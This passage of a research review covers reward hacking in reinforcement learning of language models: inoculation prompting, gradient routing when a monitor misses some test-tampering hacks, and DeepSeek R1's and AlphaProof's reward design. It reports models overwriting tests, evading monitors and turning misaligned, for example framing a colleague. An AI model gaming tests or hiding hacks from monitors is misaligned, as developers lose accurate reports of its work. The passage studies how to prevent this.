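The method can also make a model worse at following instructions. With the weaker detector, the training prompt always asked for lies, but only about a quarter of the model's emails were deceptive at the start of training. This could teach the model that instructions don't matter much. In tests, instruction following declined somewhat in this setting and less in GPT-4.1-mini. The GRPO runs lasted only about 300 updates. In a longer run, the model might start to behave the same way under both prompts, which would remove the contrast the method relies on.

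### Inoculation prompting

When the dataset is fixed, developers can't choose the prompt used to write the solutions, but they can change the prompt used in training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) apply the method to such datasets. If a dataset contains programs that work only on the visible tests, developers add a request for such programs to the training prompt and remove it after training.

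This reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings tested, without a substantial loss of the intended skills. The prompts that produced the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training worked best. This makes sense because a model that hacks when asked already gives the stored hacks a high probability under that prompt. Training then changes the model less, so less can carry over to ordinary prompts.

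During online training, the request also affects which solutions the model writes. It can make hacks appear sooner and leave fewer honest solutions to learn from. In *Steering RL Training*, some runs produced inoculated models that rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others produced models that hacked almost every time. The prompt that best prevented this hacking also reduced coding ability the most, and inoculation similarly reduced performance in *Countdown-Code*.

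Inoculation may be more useful for limiting what else a model learns from hacking. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to get around them. The models learned to hack almost every time. They also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, for example by framing a colleague for misconduct. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

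Jose and Stastny also tried to teach this attitude beforehand, with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as helpful to developers. The model expressed the intended view when questioned, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had hacked without inoculation. Inoculation during training is not fully reliable either. Jose and Stastny mention another group's replication that found no measurable benefit from it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated while learning to write insecure code could still behave badly under some harmless system prompts.

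### Gradient routing

Penalties and screening both depend on the monitor noticing a hack. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a monitor reliably misses some kinds of hack. They trained Qwen3-8B on the Countdown-Code puzzle with a monitor that recognised only one way of tampering with the tests. With penalties, the model stopped using that method but tampered in another way in about 26% of attempts. The monitor flagged nothing, so the model would have looked honest. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, screening led to the same result as penalties.

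Their alternative, *gradient routing*, uses the monitor to decide which weights learn from an attempt, without changing the attempt's reward. They add two new sets of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to discard. Unflagged attempts update both sets, while flagged attempts update only the second, at double strength. After training, they delete the second set. They also train the first set by itself on a separate task without known hacks, so that it works without the second.

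During training, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the second set, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero. The model then solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training, which was about as good as the best alternatives. Deleting one set without routing left a hack rate of about 22%, so the routing was necessary.

The undetectable hacks never became common in this experiment, probably because the detectable one still earned full reward, so the model gained nothing by switching. If the detectable hack were penalized, switching would increase the model's reward. This can't explain every result, since routing also helped in some toy tasks where undetectable hacks occurred throughout training. The researchers suggest that the discarded neurons may also absorb part of what the model learns from undetected hacks, but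 they have little evidence for this.

Ward and colleagues first had the model imitate the contaminated Countdown-Code data, and it already hacked in 4.7% of attempts when reinforcement learning began, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would discover the hack from nothing. They also deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. Routing can fail too if the full model comes to hack every time, because no honest solutions remain to learn from. Some useful skills may also end up in the neurons that developers delete.

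A version of the method for fixed datasets trained Qwen3-32B on other models' attempts at programming tasks, half of which were hacks. The monitor labelled only a fifth of the hacks. When a prompt explicitly asked for hacks on 99 new tasks, the routed model produced none, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked in about 30% of cases. Refusing such a request isn't always desirable, since developers sometimes need a model to look for loopholes. Without the request, models trained with most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. Each method was run only once, so the differences between them were unclear.

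### Planted loopholes and small models

Most of these environments make the hack unusually easy to learn. Overwriting the test function works on every problem, and the prompt names the function. Training would have fewer chances to reinforce a loophole that exists in only a few problems. EleutherAI trained Qwen models with reinforcement learning on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, and the models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The speed of discovery in *Steering RL Training* is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a model would find an obscure flaw in an ordinary training environment.

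The online experiments mostly used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter model, but its prompt contained hints about the hacks. Larger models may find hacks that these small ones would never produce, but they may also solve more problems honestly, which would reduce the benefit of hacking. Wong and colleagues trained their model to answer without written reasoning. A reasoning model might notice a loophole sooner, but its reasoning would also give a monitor more to read.

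None of these studies compared online training with training on stored solutions using the same planted loophole, but a rough calculation suggests how much the results might differ. If Qwen3-4B made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems before training, it would write about 3,200 correct solutions and at most about 14 hacks. Hacks would therefore make up less than 0.5% of a filtered dataset. They made up 1.2% of the Countdown-Code data, and training on that data left hacking near zero until reinforcement learning began. Online training starting from Qwen3-4B raised the hack rate to 79% within 200 updates.

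## Reports from laboratories that trained reasoning models

Most of the experiments so far used small models, and many used loopholes that the researchers had planted. Laboratories that build reasoning models for general use train much larger models for much longer, on rewards they hope are sound. They mostly publish recipes instead of controlled experiments, because repeating such a large run to test one component would be very expensive.

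DeepSeek has published two accounts of how it trained R1. It released the first, *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025. In September, *Nature* published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), with a long supplement.

### Alternating imitation and reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, in two ways. R1-Zero learned by online reinforcement learning alone. R1 alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning:

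1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of several thousand problems. DeepSeek kept the correct, readable ones, had DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators polish them, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. This produced a model called Dev1.
2. Dev1 trained with GRPO on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and became Dev2. It earned reward for correct answers and for reasoning in a single language.
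3. Dev2 wrote several solutions to each problem in a larger set. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. It then went back to the original base model and fine-tuned that on the whole collection, which produced Dev3.
4. Dev3 trained with reinforcement learning for another 1,700 updates, on reasoning problems and general requests, and became R1.

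The table gives scores from Guo and colleagues. The Codeforces rating comes from a programming contest site and works like a chess rating. The other columns are percentages.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | online reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 50.0 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | imitation, a few thousand solutions | 59.0 | 57.5 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
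| Dev2 | online reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | imitation, 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | online reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 65.9 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

Dev3 learned from a fixed dataset whose reasoning solutions Dev2 had generated, yet it scored slightly higher than Dev2. On the 30 AIME problems, its lead was a little over one problem. Dev3 evidently kept most of what Dev2 gained from online training. This fits the theory of imitation, because the two models share an architecture and differ only in their weights, so Dev3 can represent Dev2's policy exactly.

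Dev3's small lead over Dev2 doesn't show that imitation improved on reinforcement learning. The file included both the 200,000 other examples and problems that Dev2 had never trained on because no simple rule could check their answers. Either could have raised the scores.

The last stage is also hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues call its gains in mathematics and programming marginal. The gains on AIME and LiveCodeBench were marginal, but the model's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage.

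The results also don't show that alternating imitation with online training produces better reasoning than online training alone. R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond (75.8% versus 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% versus 78.8%). DeepSeek added the imitation stages mainly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. R1-Zero could also write up to 65,536 tokens per solution late in its training, while R1 was limited to 32,768 in its first reinforcement learning stage.

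In the supplement, the researchers give a more general reason for using both imitation and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lets a model find ways of reasoning that human examples don't contain, but it is prone to reward hacking on tasks without a reliable reward. For tasks like creative writing, they therefore rely more on imitation and run reinforcement learning only briefly.

### How fresh the data were

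DeepSeek's online stages were semi-online by Lanchantin and colleagues' definition. The model wrote 8,192 solutions at a time, and the training program split them into 16 batches and made one update with each. The last batch therefore came from a version of the model 15 updates behind the one being trained, and the average lag was 7.5 updates.

In other experiments, GRPO lost accuracy when every solution came from a version of the model 16 updates old. R1-Zero's average delay was somewhat smaller, and it kept improving for most of its 10,400 updates, so the delay didn't prevent learning at this scale. DeepSeek reports no run with fresher data, so the delay may still have reduced accuracy somewhat.

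DeepSeek also set the clipping limit in R1's first reinforcement learning stage to $\varepsilon=10$, far above a typical value like 0.2. A token in a good solution could become 11 times as probable before clipping took effect. The lower limit, $1-\varepsilon=-9$, had no effect, because a ratio of probabilities is never negative. Guo and colleagues explain that a small $\varepsilon$ stops the model from learning from many tokens, while a large one can make training unstable.

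The KL penalty was a weak constraint too. Its coefficient was 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 updates, or about 26 times over R1-Zero's run. The penalty slowed the model's drift from its starting point but didn't prevent it, which agrees with Zhang and Zhang's finding that a fixed reference can limit a model's progress.

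R1-Zero generated 512 solutions per update, about 5.3 million in total, and training used each one once. This total is nearly nine times the number of reasoning solutions in the file that trained Dev3. Training on the file took much less compute, but an online run first had to produce a model good enough to generate it.

Online training also depends on a fast checker. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long. For later versions, Guo and colleagues suggest rejection sampling on software tasks or running evaluations in the background while training continues.

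### Rewards for reasoning problems

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards instead of learned reward models. It checked final answers in mathematics and ran hidden tests on programs. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not check them reliably.

For 7,655 contest problems without public test cases, the researchers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. They discarded any test that known correct programs failed, then selected tests that caught known incorrect ones. This selection targets the errors that matter most for reward hacking, because a program that handles only a few expected inputs is likely to fail on large, random ones. The tests are less certain to catch hacks that no human contestant would have submitted.

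The 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with four to eight options, were a weaker point. Lanchantin and colleagues removed questions of this kind from their data. If a model knows the answers to half of its four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will pass 62.5% of the time on average, and one in five of its passing solutions will be a guess. Guesses can have had only a small effect on the stored dataset, because science made up about 10,000 of its roughly 627,000 reasoning examples.

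For some problems in the stored dataset, DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the answer agreed with the reference. The researchers consider rules and this kind of judge robust against reward hacking when answers are short and definite. In describing the dataset, they do not estimate how many solutions reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Rao and colleagues' mathematicians often found this fault in the passing solutions they read.

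The reward for sticking to one language is one of the few parts of the training that DeepSeek tested separately. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores. The researchers retained the reward because people find the output easier to read. A reward can lower benchmark accuracy without being faulty, since developers may want more than accuracy.

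### Reward hacking with a learned reward

General requests have no answer key, so R1's final stage used a learned reward model for helpfulness. To create its training data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times in randomised order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. The researchers also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, to avoid rewarding length itself.

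These precautions weren't enough. A plot in the supplement shows the reward rising over about 700 updates while performance on Codeforces problems falls. The researchers present this as reward hacking. They responded by using the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates.

The plot shows that the model got worse at programming as training raised this reward, but it doesn't measure the true reward, which was how helpful the answers were to people. The model may also have forgotten how to program while it trained on other requests, much as Lanchantin and colleagues' model got worse at mathematics when it trained only on chat prompts. Human ratings from the start and end of the run would help to separate the two explanations, but the supplement doesn't give any.

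A related doubt applies to R1's score on Arena-Hard, which rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the final stage. DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the preferences that trained the reward model. The benchmark uses a different judge, an OpenAI model, but it may well favor the same kinds of answers as the model that judged the training data. Human votes give some reassurance. In January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

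### Process reward models and tree search at DeepSeek

Both versions of the report include a short section, "Unsuccessful Attempts", on two methods that DeepSeek tried early on and gave up. DeepSeek adds that they might still work for others.

The first was a process reward model, to which DeepSeek raises three objections. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, using a learned model to judge steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining that model takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek found such models good at ranking finished solutions and helpful in guided search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

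DeepSeek claims that using a reward model to score reasoning steps "inevitably" leads to reward hacking. It cites the 2022 study of overoptimization by Gao, Schulman and Hilton but gives no measurements from its own runs. That study used reward models that score whole answers. The argument carries over reasonably well to models that score steps, but the evidence in DeepSeek's report doesn't justify "inevitably".

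The second method was Monte Carlo tree search, modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepSeek prompted its model to mark each step of its reasoning. A value model, trained beforehand to judge partial solutions, guided a search for answers to a collection of problems. DeepSeek then trained the reasoning model and the value model on the results and repeated the process, as in expert iteration.

DeepSeek had two problems applying tree search to text. A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, but the number of possible continuations of a text grows exponentially with length. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend each node, and the model could then get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The search also depended heavily on the value model, which guides every step, and DeepSeek found a precise one hard to train. AlphaGo improved because its value model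 kept improving, and DeepSeek couldn't reproduce that with text.

The report concludes that tree search can help a model answer questions when a good value model already exists, but that repeatedly improving a model through its own searches remains a major challenge. It gives no scores, model sizes or search budgets for the attempt.

The missing model size could matter because DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning also failed to improve 7-billion-parameter and 16-billion-parameter models meaningfully on AIME. Reinforcement learning worked when the researchers moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. If the tree search experiments used the early, smaller models, they may have failed partly because of model size.

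Model size alone doesn't determine whether reinforcement learning works, either. In a later experiment, it worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its developer's fine-tuned version. A report that a method failed is therefore weak evidence against it, especially when the report doesn't identify the model used.

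### The claim about offline tree search

DeepSeek's report doesn't contain important evidence that Hou and colleagues attribute to it in the introduction to *TreeRL*. They write that DeepSeek's work demonstrates "the limitation of distribution shift and reward hacking in offline tree search" compared with online reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek raises reward hacking as a concern when large-scale reinforcement learning optimises against a process reward model. Its discussion of tree search mentions neither reward hacking nor distribution shift. DeepSeek also didn't compare a model trained on stored search trees with one trained online on the same problems and with the same checker.

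The obstacles DeepSeek describes would also affect an online search. The space of possible text is just as large when the current model builds the tree, and a good value model is just as hard to train. TreeRL avoids these obstacles by branching from complete solutions and not using a value model, and neither choice has much to do with how recent the data are. DeepSeek's attempt also wasn't purely offline, since it retrained its policy and value models on the search results and repeated the process.

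Distribution shift may still have contributed. A value model trained on partial solutions from one round has to score partial solutions from a changed model in the next, and its errors could grow. This is a reasonable guess about why the attempt stalled, but DeepSeek didn't test it.

Hou and colleagues also cite DeepSeek for the claim that a process reward model derived from offline search adds almost nothing to reinforcement learning. This is closer to DeepSeek's report, which calls the advantages limited compared with the extra computation. But the report doesn't say that the process reward model came from tree search, and the model may have helped even if the gain didn't justify the extra computation.

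The *Nature* version keeps the section on unsuccessful attempts and adds a plot of reward hacking during an online run. This is the only reward hacking that DeepSeek has documented with data. DeepSeek didn't train on stored solutions selected by the same reward model, so the plot doesn't show that online training is riskier.

### AlphaProof

At Google DeepMind, search results did train a much stronger model. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and another system solved a fourth, which together earned a score at silver-medal level. AlphaProof's main training works as follows:

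1. A scheduling program picks one of about 80 million formal statements and asks for either a proof or a disproof.
2. The current network guides a tree search. Each branch is a *tactic*, a command that advances the proof by one step. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
3. Lean runs each tactic and rejects invalid ones. The search stops when it has a complete proof or disproof, or when it has used up its budget.
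4. The network trains to imitate the tactics in successful proofs and to predict how many steps remained. The program discards failed attempts.
5. The updated network guides later searches.

AlphaProof's training is expert iteration without separate rounds, as in AlphaZero. Strictly speaking, it is off-policy, because the search chooses which steps to continue and each training batch draws 90% of its data from a store of earlier proofs and disproofs and 10% from proofs that people wrote. The share of unfamiliar problems that AlphaProof could solve kept rising over about a million training updates.

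The network itself improved, not just the search around it. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations, and earlier versions couldn't solve that many even with far more simulations.

For reward hacking, the most important difference between AlphaProof's conditions and DeepSeek's is that Lean accepts only valid proofs, so longer searches can't fill the store with false ones. The researchers still had to close loopholes. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for an unfinished part of a proof, and the training environment rejects any tactic that uses it. The environment itself uses a similar shortcut when it splits a proof into parts, so a separate final check runs the whole proof in ordinary Lean and confirms that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

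Errors in the problems also do less harm when proofs are checked in Lean than when answers are compared with a key. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, often in several ways. On 50 olympiad problems, its first translation was right only 60% of the time. But a proof of a mistranslated statement is still a valid proof of that statement, and AlphaProof can disprove statements that the translation has made false. By contrast, training against an answer key rewards wrong solutions when the key is wrong, as it was for nearly all the unsolved problems that Guan and colleagues checked.

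Lean also removes much of the difficulty that DeepSeek had in defining and judging steps. Each tactic is a clear unit, and after each one Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved. If two tactics lead to the same situation, the search can merge them. The possible tactics are still open-ended because a tactic is a piece of text, so AlphaProof tries a limited sample at each point and adds more where the search looks promising.

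AlphaProof's value estimate also has a precise target, which is the number of tactics left in the proof, counted along its longest branch. Every finished proof provides this number at each point, and human proofs gave the network its first examples. When solutions are written in ordinary prose, developers usually have to estimate a partial solution's value from a few sampled continuations. A bad estimate in AlphaProof wastes computation but can't get a false proof accepted.

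The main training took about 80,000 processor-days, and translating the problems took another 100,000. DeepSeek's entire training of R1-Zero and R1 took about 6,100, but on different processors, so the comparison is rough.

Hubert and colleagues didn't remove these advantages one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. AlphaProof shows that repeated training on search results can work for mathematics under favourable conditions. It doesn't show that tree search was necessary, because the researchers didn't also train the same network on independent attempts instead of tree search.

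### More search or more training

AlphaProof uses a second way of turning search results into training data when a long search can't solve a problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original with the same loop as before. The table gives results on past olympiad problems, excluding geometry.

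| Method | Computation per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 processor-minutes | 33.2% |
| Search | 12 processor-hours | 43.7% |
| Training on variants | 50 processor-days | 53.9% |
| Training on variants | 500 processor-days | 58.3% |

Hubert and colleagues say that this training often solves problems that more search alone would not. The figures are consistent with that but don't establish it. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours takes 360 times as much computation and adds 10.5 points. Moving from 12 hours of search to 50 days of training takes another 100 times as much and adds a further 10.2 points. A fair test would also run the search alone for 50 processor-days per problem.

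The team also used checked samples to improve the translator. For problems with a known correct translation, the model wrote new reasoning and translations, and a small version of AlphaProof tried to prove each translation equivalent to the correct one. Examples that passed were used in the next round of fine-tuning, and the training set grew from about 7,000 to 70,000 examples. Hubert and colleagues compare this to STaR. The check is much stricter than matching a final answer, but it covers only the translation, not the reasoning that led to it.

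### On-policy distillation in later pipelines

Laboratories have since added on-policy distillation to their training methods. Cui and colleagues cite the Qwen team's 2025 report and 2026 reports from DeepSeek and the Kimi team as examples of its use in large-scale training.

The same paper's results are a reason for caution when a laboratory reports only its successful runs. The student that collapsed into repetition had a Qwen model as its teacher and was trained with a KL penalty towards the starting model. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, the same value that DeepSeek used for R1. The losses differ in other ways, so the two penalties may not have equal effects. Still, a small KL penalty isn't enough to prevent this kind of collapse in on-policy distillation.

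### What the first DeepSeek report left out

The two versions of DeepSeek's report show how much a laboratory's account can omit. In the January version, DeepSeek explained that learned reward models can lead to reward hacking, but left out the plot of it happening and the 400-update limit on the preference reward. That version also omitted the clipping limit and the 16 batches per round of generation, so readers could only guess how on-policy R1's training was.

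The later version also shows that R1-Zero's accuracy and solution length both jumped after about 8,200 updates, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length. Its final score therefore reflects the longer limit as well as more training.

R1-Zero sampled its own solutions, but it may have learned some of its habits from other models. DeepSeek says that it didn't deliberately include OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining, but that some of the web pages in its data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B was partly a control for this, because that model came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Qwen2-Math-7B also improved a great deal, so exposure to earlier reasoning models can't fully explain such gains.

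Outside scientists examined DeepSeek's models before *Nature* published the paper, a rarity for an AI company, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Such an examination can confirm how well the finished models perform, but it is much less useful for finding out why an abandoned method failed, because DeepSeek hasn't described in detail the models and data it used to test that method.
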